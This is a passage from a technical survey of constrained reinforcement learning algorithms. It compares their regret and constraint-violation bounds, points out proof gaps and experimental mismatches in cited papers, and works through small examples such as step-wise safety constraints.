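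The law of total variance makes this general. Let $T$ be the total cost of a simulated episode. The expected value of $T$ shifts with every random event along the way, which means the first state, each action and each next state. Each shift averages zero whatever came before it, so the shifts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $T$. The $\sigma_h^2$ are the shares that belong to the next states. Since $T$ lies between 0 and $H$,

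$$\mathbb E_k\Bigl[\sum_{h}\sigma_h^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\operatorname{Var}(T)\;\le\;\frac{H^2}{4}.$$

Yu and colleagues prove a bound of $2H^2$, which is looser but grows at the same rate. Bounding each $\sigma_h$ by $H$ separately would give $H^3$.

If every step has the same number of visits, the last move is to apply Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time over the steps:

$$\mathbb E_k\Bigl[\sum_h\sigma_h\Bigr]\;\le\;\sqrt{H\cdot 2H^2}=\sqrt2\,H^{1.5}\quad\text{instead of } H^2 .$$

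### The new penalty

This saving applies to an episode as a whole, through the square root of a sum, but a linear program can only charge each action separately. Yu and colleagues therefore use the inequality $\sqrt{xy}\le\tfrac12(x/\alpha+\alpha y)$, which holds for any positive $\alpha$, and fix $\alpha$ in advance. In their 2024 preprint, the penalty after $n+1$ visits is

$$U=8\sqrt H\Bigl(2\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n}}+\frac{14SL}{3n}\Bigr)+4S\sqrt{\frac{HA}{K}}+\frac{2\sqrt{HK/A}\,L+\eta}{n},$$

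where $\eta$ is slightly more than $10^4H^2S^2L^2$. The agent plans with costs of $\hat c+\sqrt{L/n}+U$, up to the difference of one visit.

The first part has $\sqrt H$ where DOPE has $H$. The second part does not shrink with more visits. Over $K$ episodes it adds up to order $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$, which is just small enough for the final bound. The very large $\eta$ covers the products of two errors.

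The formula requires the agent to know $K$ from the start, and it makes the opening phase longer when $K$ is larger. Yu and colleagues give the number of baseline episodes as $H^3S^2A/(\tau-c_0)^2$ up to logarithms, with no dependence on $K$. That can't be right, because one part of the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt K/n$, so the number of visits needed to make that part small grows with $\sqrt K$. The longer opening phase adds regret of order at most $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$, which doesn't change the order of the regret bound.

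### A penalty that grows with more data

While working on DOPE+, Yu and colleagues found a flaw in DOPE's penalty. DOPE's range for a transition probability is narrowest for events that have always or never happened, so an unexpected outcome can widen it. Suppose an action has led to the same state 1,000 times and then leads to a different one. With $L=21$, DOPE's radius for each of these two states rises from 0.098 to 0.107, even though the agent has more data.

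No plan becomes unsafe as a result, since the wider range is still valid. But DOPE stops using the baseline as soon as the baseline is feasible, and its proof relies on the baseline staying feasible from then on. If the penalty can rise, the baseline may become infeasible, which could leave the program with no solution.

The repair is to replace the sum of the radii with the largest value it can take, $2\sqrt{SL/n}+14SL/(3n)$, which depends only on the number of visits. This change removes DOPE's advantage in tasks with predictable moves. In the three-state task of the last section, DOPE would have to play the baseline for about 74,000 episodes instead of 5,700. Yu and colleagues also write DOPE's penalty with a factor of $2H$ instead of $H$, which raises this to about 261,000 episodes, more than OptPess-LP's 219,000.

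A simpler repair seems possible. Because all the ranges hold at once with high probability, the agent could keep the narrowest one it has computed for each transition. The penalty could then never rise, and it would stay small for predictable transitions.

### The regret bound and a gap in its proof

The regret bound for DOPE+ is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^{2.5}}{\tau-c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\right).$$

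The leading term of DOPE+'s regret bound exceeds the unconstrained lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt S\cdot H/(\tau-c_0)$. If the margin $\tau-c_0$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, this factor is $\sqrt S$ up to a constant. Yu and colleagues described this as nearly matching the lower bound in their 2024 preprint, but they state the $\sqrt S$ gap instead in the abstract of the 2025 version, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

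However, the preprint's proof has a gap. As in DOPE, the reward bonus is $H/(\tau-c_0)$ times the cost penalty, plus an allowance for errors in the estimates. But DOPE+ also caps the resulting reward at $1+\sqrt L$, which can stop exploration. In the example from the section on OptPess-LP, the agent had to explore a risky action to beat a third action it already knew. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, DOPE+ would cap the risky action's reward at about 4.9 and add more than two million to its cost. With a budget of 0.4, the agent can then give the risky action almost no probability, so it plays the third action forever and its regret grows in proportion to $K$.

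The proof does not account for this because it bounds the shortfall with the visit-count sum. That sum only applies to policies the agent plays, but the shortfall is that of a mixture of $\pi^*$ and the baseline, which the agent may never play. Removing the cap restores DOPE's argument, but another step of the proof needs capped rewards, so proving the bound of $H^{2.5}$ would require a new argument for that step.

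### The simulation

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified version of the three-state task. Each episode has 30 steps. One action has zero reward and zero cost, and usually leaves the agent in the same state. The other has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the state, and moves the agent to another state with probability 0.8. The agent observes noisy rewards and costs. The budget is 18, the baseline is a random policy with an expected cost below 15, and $\delta$ is 0.01. Averaged over five runs of 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither exceeded the budget.

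The plots start only when each algorithm's program first has a solution, so they leave out the opening phase, where most of the difference between DOPE and OptPess-LP arose.

The runs also can't have used the penalty in the theorem. With $L\approx22$, $\eta$ is about 39 billion. Even after 200,000 visits, the most that any action could have at one step, the penalty would add about 196,000 to a cost that is at most 1. The baseline would appear to exceed the budget for more than a trillion episodes. Without $\eta$, the remaining terms still add up to about 67 over an episode with a budget of 18, and DOPE's repaired penalty gives about 68. The programs did become feasible in the experiment, so the code must have used smaller penalties, though the appendix mentions no scaling.

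This makes the result hard to interpret. In the printed formulas, the two penalties are nearly the same size for this task once $\eta$ is removed. The coefficient $8\sqrt H$ is smaller than $2H$ only when episodes have more than 16 steps, and at 30 steps the other new terms offset the difference. So the formulas don't explain why DOPE+ did better, and the absence of constraint violations with smaller penalties isn't evidence about the theorem.

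### Is the price of the margin unavoidable?

The unconstrained lower bound is for problems without a budget, so it can't show whether the factor $H/(\tau-c_0)$ is necessary. The bandit lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues depends on the margin $\tau-c_0$, but only in a term that doesn't grow with $K$.

A one-step example suggests that the growing term needs it too. Let the budget be 0.4. A safe action earns nothing and costs 0.1, and a risky action earns 1 and costs 0.4 on average, so the best policy always takes the risky one. Suppose the risky action costs either 0 or 1 each time. After 2,500 tries, its average cost has a standard error of about 0.01, so the agent can't reliably tell a true cost of 0.40 from one of 0.41. At 0.41, it could take the risky action in only 0.3/0.31 of the episodes, or 97%. An agent that has to be safe in both cases must keep to that limit in both, so it gives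 up 3% of the reward if the true cost is 0.40. If the safe action cost 0.37, the limit would be 0.03/0.04, or 75%.

Once the standard error is small compared with the margin, the loss per episode is roughly the standard error divided by the margin. Over $K$ episodes this adds up to the order of $\sqrt K/(\tau-c_0)$. A better algorithm can't avoid this loss, because the data don't contain the information it would need. An agent allowed to exceed the cost limit slightly can avoid it by taking the risky action every time.

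For longer episodes there is a theorem by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022). It concerns the number of samples needed to find a policy that is within budget and within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The learner may use a simulator that can start from any state and action, and it may overspend while it learns. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, translate the result from endless discounted tasks to episodes, where it becomes

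$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{episodes},\qquad \zeta=\tau-\min_\pi V_c(\pi).$$

The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the margin of the policy with the lowest expected cost, so it is at least as large as the margin of any baseline. The translation is stated without a separate proof.

The theorem also limits regret. Suppose an agent stays within budget in all $K$ episodes and has regret $C\sqrt K$. One of its $K$ policies, drawn at random, is then within budget and falls short of the best reward by $C/\sqrt K$ on average. If $C$ were far below $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SA}/\zeta$, the agent would have found a good safe policy faster than the theorem shows is possible. Knowing a baseline in advance changes this limit little, because a learner that may overspend can find a low-cost policy in about $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ episodes, a small part of the total when $\varepsilon$ is small.

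So for an agent that must never exceed its cost budget, the relevant lower bound is $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAK}/\zeta$. The table shows the leading terms in the running case, where we assume the baseline is the policy with the lowest cost and both margins are 3.

| Leading term of regret | Order | Multiple of the unconstrained lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$ | 105 |
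| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$ | 33 |
| DOPE+ (claimed) | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$ | 10.5 |
| Lower bound, no violation | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAK}/\zeta$ | 3.3 |
| Lower bound, no constraint | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 |

If the DOPE+ bound holds, it has the best possible power of $H$ and exceeds the best possible regret by a factor of $\sqrt S$ when the baseline's expected cost is close to the lowest of any policy. If the baseline's expected cost is higher, $\tau-c_0$ may be much smaller than $\zeta$. An agent that looked for a lower-cost baseline as it learned might then do better in the long run.

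### What the 2026 result adds

Liu, Li and Yang also give an algorithm that reaches these limits for a somewhat easier goal. The agent learns from ordinary episodes, without a simulator, and at the end returns one policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The agent knows the rewards and costs and has to learn only the dynamics, though Liu, Li and Yang say the extension to unknown rewards and costs is easy.

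If the returned policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. That is the lower bound for learning with no constraint, so a budget that allows small violations requires no extra episodes, up to logarithms. If the policy has to be within budget, the number of episodes rises to $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which matches the lower bound above. In the running case with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=3$, the two numbers are 50,000 and about 560,000, before constants and logarithms. With $\zeta=0.3$, the first stays the same and the second rises to 56 million.

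Neither number contains the extra factor of $S$ that a regret bound like DOPE's would give. That factor usually comes from the way errors in the estimated dynamics distort a plan. If the later values are fixed before the agent sees the data, errors in different directions largely cancel, and the distortion at one step is about $\sigma_h/\sqrt n$. If the planner chooses its policy after seeing the data, the later values can line up with the errors in all $S$ probabilities, and the distortion can reach $\sigma_h\sqrt{S/n}$. Backward induction limits this by settling the later steps before using the estimates for the current one, but a budget removes that protection because it ties all the steps together.

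Liu, Li and Yang get it back by replacing the budget with a penalty per unit of cost. When the penalty is fixed, backward induction works again. They allow only penalties from a finite grid, so the proof has to cover only a limited number of plans. The agent updates its estimated dynamics only when some visit count has doubled.

The stricter guarantee is still much weaker than DOPE's. The agent plans with *lower* bounds on costs and compensates by reducing the budget by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, or 0.15 in the running case, so it has to know $\zeta$. Early in learning, its errors can be far larger than this reduction, and it may exceed the original budget. The policy it returns is drawn at random from all the policies it has played, and the proof bounds only their signed violation, so someone who deploys it may get an early policy that exceeds the budget.

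The gap of $\sqrt S$ therefore remains for an agent that must stay within budget in every episode. A grid of prices might help there, since it would also allow narrower upper bounds on the cost of each candidate policy. But the agent would still need a baseline policy for the early episodes, and the analysis would have to prove that overestimating costs doesn't stop the agent from exploring.

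## Primal-dual methods, which price the constraint

Primal-dual methods replace the budget constraint in the planning problem with a penalty on each unit of cost. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays under. With a fixed penalty, cost is negative reward, so Bellman's principle holds again and the agent can plan by backward induction instead of solving a linear program.

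This saves a great deal of computation, and some of these methods also work without a baseline policy. However, most of them bound only signed violation.

### One round of the algorithm

The price is what optimisation textbooks call a Lagrange multiplier. At a price $p$, the agent maximises

$$V_r(\pi)-p\,\bigl(V_c(\pi)-\tau\bigr).$$

The term $p\tau$ is the same for every policy, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-pc$.

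In the one-step example, the safe action is worth $0.2-0.1p$ and the risky one $0.9-0.7p$. These are equal at $p\approx1.17$, which is the extra reward that one more unit of budget allows. The agent always takes the risky action when $p$ is below this value and always takes the safe one when $p$ is above it.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the agent keeps a running balance $\lambda$ of its overspending and sets the price to $\lambda/\eta$. A larger $\eta$ makes the price move more slowly. In each episode, the agent

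1. updates its estimates of rewards, costs and dynamics,
2. plans by backward induction on reward minus price times cost,
3. adds the plan's predicted cost minus the budget to $\lambda$, which never goes below zero,
4. plays the plan.

Backward induction also makes it easy to truncate impossible values at every step, which Efroni and colleagues could not do in their linear program.

### OptPess-PrimalDual, which keeps a reserve

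OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, replaces the baseline policy with a single number, the expected cost $c_0<\tau$ of some safe policy.

It uses the same multiple of the confidence radius as OptPess-LP, but subtracts it from costs:

$$r^+=\hat r+(1+HS)\beta,\qquad c^-=\hat c-(1+HS)\beta .$$

So it is optimistic about each cost. Its pessimism is in a reserve $\varepsilon_k$, which tightens the budget in episode $k$ to $\tau-\varepsilon_k$ and shrinks over time. With $\tilde V_c$ for the predicted cost, truncated at zero, the balance changes by

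$$\lambda_{k+1}=\bigl[\lambda_k+\tilde V_c(\pi_k)+\varepsilon_k-\tau\bigr]_+,\qquad \eta_k=(\tau-c_0)H\sqrt k .$$

Early on, the reserve may be so large that no policy meets the tightened budget. A linear program would then have no solution, but a primal-dual agent can still find the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier.

The violation bound comes from adding up the balance. Since $\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\tilde V_c(\pi_k)+\varepsilon_k-\tau$, each plan's predicted overrun is at most $\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k-\varepsilon_k$. Over $K$ episodes all the intermediate balances cancel, so

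$$\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-\tau\bigr)\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-\tilde V_c(\pi_k)\bigr)}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\lambda_{K+1}}_{\text{final balance}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\varepsilon_k}_{\text{total reserve}} .$$

The prediction error grows as $\sqrt K$ for the usual reason. Its bound is $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AKZ_K}$ plus smaller terms, where $Z_k=\log(16S^2AHk/\delta)$.

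The final balance also grows as $\sqrt K$. Once the reserve is below half of the margin $\tau-c_0$, some policy meets the tightened budget with room to spare. If the price is then above about $8H/(\tau-c_0)$, the penalty for overspending outweighs the extra reward, and the balance tends to fall. Multiplying this price by $\eta_K$ gives a balance of about $8H^2\sqrt K$, plus a constant left over from the early episodes.

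Liu and colleagues choose the reserve to outgrow both:

$$\varepsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{Z_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,Z_k}} .$$

This expression is the derivative of $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AkZ_k}$ with respect to $k$, so the total reserve is about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AKZ_K}$. That covers the prediction error and leaves a fifth of the reserve for the balance, which is enough in all but the smallest problems. The remainder is a constant independent of $K$.

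Each unit of budget that the agent holds in reserve can reduce its reward by up to $H/(\tau-c_0)$ units. Over all episodes, this gives regret of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(\tau-c_0)$, the same leading term as for OptPess-LP.

The constant is very large. In the running case, with a budget of 5 and a margin of 3, the reserve starts at about 150,000 in the first episode and takes 23 billion episodes to fall below half of the margin. The bound on violation is more than 100 billion units of cost. This bound is uninformative for shorter runs, since no agent can exceed the budget by more than 5 per episode.

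With such a reserve, the price reaches about 3,500 units of reward per unit of cost by the second episode, and the balance can't fall until the reserve drops below the budget, which takes about two billion episodes. Until then, the agent mostly looks for the policy with the lowest plausible cost and gives little weight to reward. It can still exceed the budget, because an untried action has a very low plausible cost. By comparison, OptPess-LP left an easy baseline after about 15 million episodes.

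### Sampling a model

*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) keeps the reserve and the price but drops the confidence bounds. Its algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts from a prior distribution over the dynamics and updates it by Bayes's rule. Before each episode, it draws one model from the current distribution and plans as if that model were true. A rarely tried action looks good in some draws and bad in others, so the agent sometimes tries it without an exploration bonus.

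Instead of optimism, the proof uses the fact that the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution given the data so far. The best reward in the sampled model therefore equals the best reward in the true model on average. The sampled model can overestimate or underestimate costs, and these errors again add up to order $\sqrt K$. A reserve of the same form as before, of order $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{A/k}$ up to logarithms, cancels them.

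The regret bound is of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(\tau-c_0)$, with a constant bound on signed violation. This looks as good as the bound claimed for DOPE+, but the setting is easier because the agent knows the rewards and costs, and the dynamics are the same at every step. Both bounds are averages over tasks drawn from the prior, so they don't limit regret or violation on any particular task. They also require every model the prior allows to have a policy with cost at most $c_0$.

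Kalagarla and colleagues compared Safe PSRL with DOPE over 400,000 episodes of the media streaming task, with a buffer of 10 packets and a budget of five fast transmissions. DOPE's regret grew almost linearly for most of the run, while Safe PSRL's flattened much earlier. Safe PSRL exceeded the budget in a few early episodes, but its signed violation was negative after that.

They multiplied the reserve by 0.05 "to avoid excessive pessimism". Without this change, the reserve would still be 17.5 in the last episode, against a budget of 5, so no policy could have met the tightened budget in any episode. With it, the reserve ends at 0.88. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of the algorithm that produced the good result.

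The test also can't show the benefit of not needing a safe policy. The agent knows that cost here is the use of the fast service, so always choosing the slow service obviously has zero cost, and DOPE could have used that policy as its safe baseline.

### Triple-Q, which learns without a model

All the algorithms so far estimate transition probabilities, of which there are $S^2AH$. The algorithm in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) stores only two numbers for each state, action and step: the reward and the cost that the agent expects from there to the end of the episode. The running case needs 1,000 of these numbers instead of 5,000 probabilities.

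Their algorithm, Triple-Q, is named after these two tables, which reinforcement learning calls Q-functions, and a "virtual queue" $Z$, which is the balance under another name. Wei and colleagues require a utility to stay above a threshold. In terms of costs, the agent in state $s$ takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q_h(s,a)-\frac Z\eta\,G_h(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward to come and $G$ the expected cost to come. After each step, it moves the entry for the previous action towards the observed reward plus the entry for the action it has just taken. For $G$ it does the same with costs. A bonus keeps $Q$ optimistically high and $G$ optimistically low.

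Triple-Q updates both tables using the action actually taken, because it needs reward and cost estimates for the same policy. Standard Q-learning would use the best next action in each table, so one table would describe the policy with the most reward and the other the policy with the least cost.

An agent with a model can compute the best plan for a new price immediately. Triple-Q has no model, and the entries in its tables describe behaviour under the old price, so it has to relearn them from new episodes. It therefore changes the price only once per "frame" of $K^{0.6}$ episodes. At the start of each frame, it resets its visit counts so that new data quickly replace the old. With $K = 100{,}000$ episodes, a frame lasts 1,000 episodes and the price changes 100 times.

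The regret therefore grows as $K^{0.8}$. With a hundred times as many episodes, it is about 40 times as large, whereas a bound of order $\sqrt K$ would be 10 times as large. Triple-Q needs no baseline and no value for the margin, and Wei and colleagues prove that its violation is zero when $K$ is large enough. But this is signed violation, so the result is much weaker than the zero for OptPess-LP. The theorem also requires about $3\times10^{54}$ episodes in the running case with a margin of 3.

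### How overruns and underruns alternate

In the one-step example, suppose the agent knows all rewards and costs, so it only has to learn the price. It starts with a price of zero and uses $\eta=10$.

The agent takes the risky action for 39 episodes, each 0.3 over budget. The balance is then 11.7 and the price 1.17, just above the point where the safe action becomes better. The agent takes the safe action, is 0.3 under budget, and the price drops to 1.14. So it takes the risky action again and alternates from then on.

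| Episodes | Signed violation | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 1,506 |

The cumulative signed violation stops growing once the Lagrange multiplier stops rising. After 10,000 episodes it averages about 0.001 per episode, but the agent still exceeds the budget in every other episode. A constant reserve of 0.01 hardly helps. It would bring the cumulative signed violation down to zero after about 1,200 episodes, but the agent would still take the risky action 48% of the time.

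A better rule for setting the Lagrange multiplier can't fix this. Backward induction returns one action for each state, so its policies are deterministic, and in this example every deterministic policy either earns 0.35 less than the best policy or exceeds the budget by 0.3. If regret counts only the positive part of each episode's loss, an algorithm that plays only deterministic policies must therefore have regret or hard violation that grows linearly in $K$. OptPess-PrimalDual, Safe PSRL and Triple-Q all play only deterministic policies.

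Randomised policies are necessary but not sufficient. The more gradual of the two penalty algorithms of Efroni and colleagues shifts action probabilities a little in each episode, but it still oscillates. While the price is below 1.17, the risky action becomes more likely, and its probability is rising fastest when it reaches one half. Beyond that point the agent is over budget and the price rises, but the probability keeps rising until the price reaches 1.17. By then the agent is well over budget, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

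Müller and colleagues observed these swings in simulations of random tasks with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the cost conflict with the reward because otherwise a random task would hardly test the constraint. They tried six settings for each algorithm and averaged the best setting over five runs. Both penalty algorithms from Efroni and colleagues kept going over budget throughout the simulation. Larger step sizes made the swings faster but no smaller.

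### Three ways to bound hard violation

**OptAug-CMDP.** The swings arise because the agent commits to a whole plan at a price that doesn't depend on the plan. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let the price rise with the plan's own overrun. With rewards maximised, OptAug-CMDP chooses a policy and plausible dynamics that maximise

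$$\tilde V_r(\pi)-\frac1{2\eta}\Bigl[\lambda+\eta\bigl(\tilde V_c(\pi)-\tau\bigr)\Bigr]_+^2,$$

and then sets $\lambda$ to the expression in the bracket. Here $\lambda$ is itself the price, and $\eta$ multiplies the overrun. The square makes each further unit of cost more expensive than the last, so the best plan can be a mixture. In the one-step example with $\eta=10$, the first plan takes the risky action with probability 0.69, which is 0.117 over budget. The price then jumps straight to 1.17, and every later plan uses the correct probability of 0.5.

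When the agent also has to learn the task, regret and hard violation are both of order $H^2\sqrt{SNAK}$, where $N$ is again the largest number of possible next states. This agrees with the corrected bound for OptCMDP.

OptAug-CMDP needs a baseline policy and its margin so that its proof can bound the dual variable, not to keep exploration safe. The planner picks dynamics that suit its own policy, and the baseline could appear to exceed the budget under those dynamics, in which case the bound would fail. The agent therefore plays the baseline first, for about two million episodes in the running case with a margin of 3, ignoring constants and logarithms. After that it plans with optimistically low cost estimates, and its overruns can grow as $\sqrt K$, so the paper's description of the algorithm as "provably safe" while exploring is too strong.

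Because of the square, one pass of backward induction no longer solves the planning problem. The agent has to make many passes, each on a linear approximation. Under the settings in the proof, the number of passes grows as the fifth power of the episode number. A thousand episodes after the opening phase, the bound allows for more than $10^{18}$ passes in the running case. Solving one linear program would take far less computation.

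**Regularisation.** Müller and colleagues (2024) damp the swings instead. They add a reward for randomness to the policy's objective and shrink the price slightly each round, both with weight $\kappa$. Each round only requires evaluating the current policy, which takes even less computation than planning. In the same simulations, the damped algorithm settled near the best safe policy but did worse than the undamped ones on the signed measures.

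This gave the first bound on hard violation for an efficient primal-dual method. The bounds on violation and regret are both of order $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$, so halving the bound on average violation per episode takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

The damping itself causes much of this violation. The price keeps decaying, so it holds steady only if the agent keeps exceeding the budget by $\kappa$ times the price. For 10,000 episodes, the theorem's value of $\kappa$ is 0.27. With that value, the algorithm converges in the one-step example to a policy that costs 0.565 against a budget of 0.4. This overrun of 0.165 is worse than the alternating agent's average of 0.15. With the theorem's value for a million episodes, the overrun is still 0.13. Müller and colleagues say that their theoretical settings take many episodes to show a benefit, and they chose the settings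 for their simulations by experiment. They also suggest tightening the budget slightly so that most episodes are strictly within the original one.

**A price with two values.** *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* reduces the rate to $\sqrt K$ for both regret and hard violation. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, switches between two fixed prices instead of searching for the right one. After each episode, it computes an optimistic estimate of the cost of the policy it just played. If that estimate is within budget, the price is zero. Otherwise it is $(H+1)/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin of any policy. In the one-step example, the high price is 6.67, nearly six times what the extra reward is worth.

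With this multiplier, no policy can beat $\pi^*$ by exceeding the budget. If a policy is $x$ over budget, mixing it with the lowest-cost policy in proportions $\zeta$ to $x$ gives a policy exactly on budget, which can't earn more than $\pi^*$. The original policy therefore earns at most $Hx/\zeta$ more than $\pi^*$, but its penalty is $(H+1)x/\zeta$, which leaves it at least $x/\zeta$ below $\pi^*$.

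Because the price jumps, the agent needs a learning method that can handle rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. CPD-PO uses one by Luo and colleagues, which adjusts action probabilities state by state. Such a method's total reward after charges falls short of any fixed policy's by at most order $\sqrt K$. One such fixed policy is $\pi^*$, which incurs no charges because it is within budget. No policy the agent plays can beat $\pi^*$ after charges, so good episodes can't offset bad ones. Every overrun of $x$ adds at least $x/\zeta$ to the shortfall, so the hard violation is also at most of order $\sqrt K$. This argument omits estimation errors, which add terms of the same order.

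The dual variable still oscillates, but the policy responds to it only in small steps, so the constraint violations shrink. CPD-PO needs to know $\zeta$ but not a policy that achieves it.

| Algorithm | Needed in advance | Regret | Violation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | cost of some safe policy | $\sqrt K$ | constant | signed |
| Safe PSRL | prior, and a safe cost for all its models | $\sqrt K$ | constant | signed |
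| Triple-Q | nothing about the task | $K^{0.8}$ | zero for huge $K$ | signed |
| OptAug-CMDP | baseline and its margin | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | hard |
| Regularised method | margin of some safe policy | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | hard |
| CPD-PO | largest margin $\zeta$ | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | hard |

OptCMDP had already achieved $\sqrt K$ for both measures without knowing any margin, so CPD-PO's contribution is to reduce the computation. None of the methods in the table keeps every episode within budget.

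### When the budget is unknown too

In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) study an agent that does not know its budget and has to estimate it from noisy samples, which it observes along with rewards and costs. Their algorithm, SPOT, is a gradual primal-dual method that uses the estimated budget when it updates the dual variable.

When the budget is uncertain, planning with the lower end of its range is pessimistic, because the agent allows itself less than it may have, and planning with the upper end is optimistic. This is the reverse of an uncertain cost, where the upper end is the pessimistic one. Zuo and He require a value to stay above a threshold, so their pessimistic threshold is also the upper one. A designer can also choose any point in between.

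SPOT is pessimistic only about the budget. Both of its versions plan with low estimates of costs, so even the pessimistic version, which lowers the budget, doesn't guarantee that an episode is safe. Zuo and He prove bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on regret and signed violation for both versions, and they conclude that pessimism reduces violations but increases regret. The bounds support only the claim about regret. With one constraint, the pessimistic version's regret bound is larger by up to a factor of order $\sqrt{SA}$, but the two violation bounds are of the same order. The paper reports no experiments that could settle the question.

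The cautious version also assumes that some policy meets the pessimistic budget with room to spare, which is false early on. The radius of the budget estimate starts at $H$, so the pessimistic budget starts at or below zero. In the running case with 10,000 episodes, the radius takes about 890 samples to fall below a margin of 3. SPOT can still run during this time, because it can plan for any given value of the dual variable, but the theorem doesn't apply yet.

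Zuo and He also want to handle budgets that change over time, so SPOT averages only its most recent samples, taken from a fixed fraction of all episodes so far. If the fraction is one half and the budget changes at episode 1,000, old samples affect the estimate for another 1,000 episodes. If the budget changes at episode 100,000, they affect it for another 100,000. The accuracy theorem compares the estimate with a single fixed mean, so it gives no guarantee for a budget that keeps changing.

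## Limits on every single action

An episode budget lets an agent save cost at one step and spend it at another. But a car that keeps to its lane for nine steps shouldn't be free to leave it at the tenth. A step-wise constraint limits the mean cost of each action separately:

$$c_h(s_h,a_h)\le\tau\quad\text{at every step } h \text{ of every episode}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit for one action, and hard violation is the sum of the overruns across all steps in all episodes. A low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. In most of this work, the agent also can't randomize between a low-cost action and a high-cost one. In the one-step example, that leaves only the safe action.

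In return, planning gets easier. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that such a constraint only removes some actions from each state. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, so backward induction works again and some deterministic policy is optimal.

The limit still applies to the average cost over outcomes. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of a crash at each step, or a 9.6% chance of at least one crash over ten steps.

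### Dead ends and the safe subgraph

An action can respect the limit and still be unsafe, because it may lead to a state where every action breaks the limit. Suppose a robot has three steps, two actions in each state and a cost limit of 0.2 per action. It starts in a hall, where going left leads to a yard. Going right leads to the yard with probability 0.9 and to a ramp with probability 0.1. Both moves cost nothing, as does every action in the yard, which the robot never leaves. On the ramp, braking costs 0.1 and takes the robot onto ice, while accelerating costs 0.6 and takes it to the yard. On the ice, both actions cost 0.8.

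The way to find the safe actions is to work backwards:

- At step 3, the ice has no action within the limit, so it is a dead end.
- At step 2, accelerating on the ramp costs too much and braking leads to the ice, so the ramp is a dead end too.
- At step 1, going right can lead to the ramp, so it is unsafe. Only going left is safe.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, write the general rule as a recursion. Let $\mathcal V_h$ be the set of states at step $h$ from which the agent can stay safe, with $\mathcal V_{H+1}$ containing all states. Then for $h=H,\dots,1$,

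$$\mathcal A_h(s)=\bigl\{a:\ c_h(s,a)\le\tau\ \text{ and every possible next state is in } \mathcal V_{h+1}\bigr\},\qquad \mathcal V_h=\{s:\ \mathcal A_h(s)\ne\varnothing\}.$$

These states and actions, with the moves between them, form the safe subgraph. A policy is safe if it never leaves it.

An episode budget would allow the robot to go right and then brake, because its expected cost for the whole episode is $0.1\times(0.1+0.8)=0.09$, far below a budget of $3\times0.2=0.6$. Under the step-wise constraint, going right would be unsafe even if the chance of reaching the ramp were one in a million.

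### Extending a known safe set

OptPess-LP can try an action of uncertain cost by giving it a small probability, so that it adds little to the expected total cost. A deterministic agent with a limit on each action can't do this. If an untried action's cost is unrelated to the costs of the others, the agent can learn it only by taking the action, which may break the limit. Methods that never break the limit therefore need the costs of different actions to be related.

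The usual pattern is linear. Each state and action has a list of $d$ known numbers, called features, and the mean cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose the only feature is speed, from 0 to 1, and the mean cost is $\gamma$ times the speed. The agent knows that $\gamma$ is at most 1, and the limit on the mean cost is 0.4, so speeds up to 0.4 are certainly safe. If $\gamma$ is really 0.5, the highest safe speed is 0.8.

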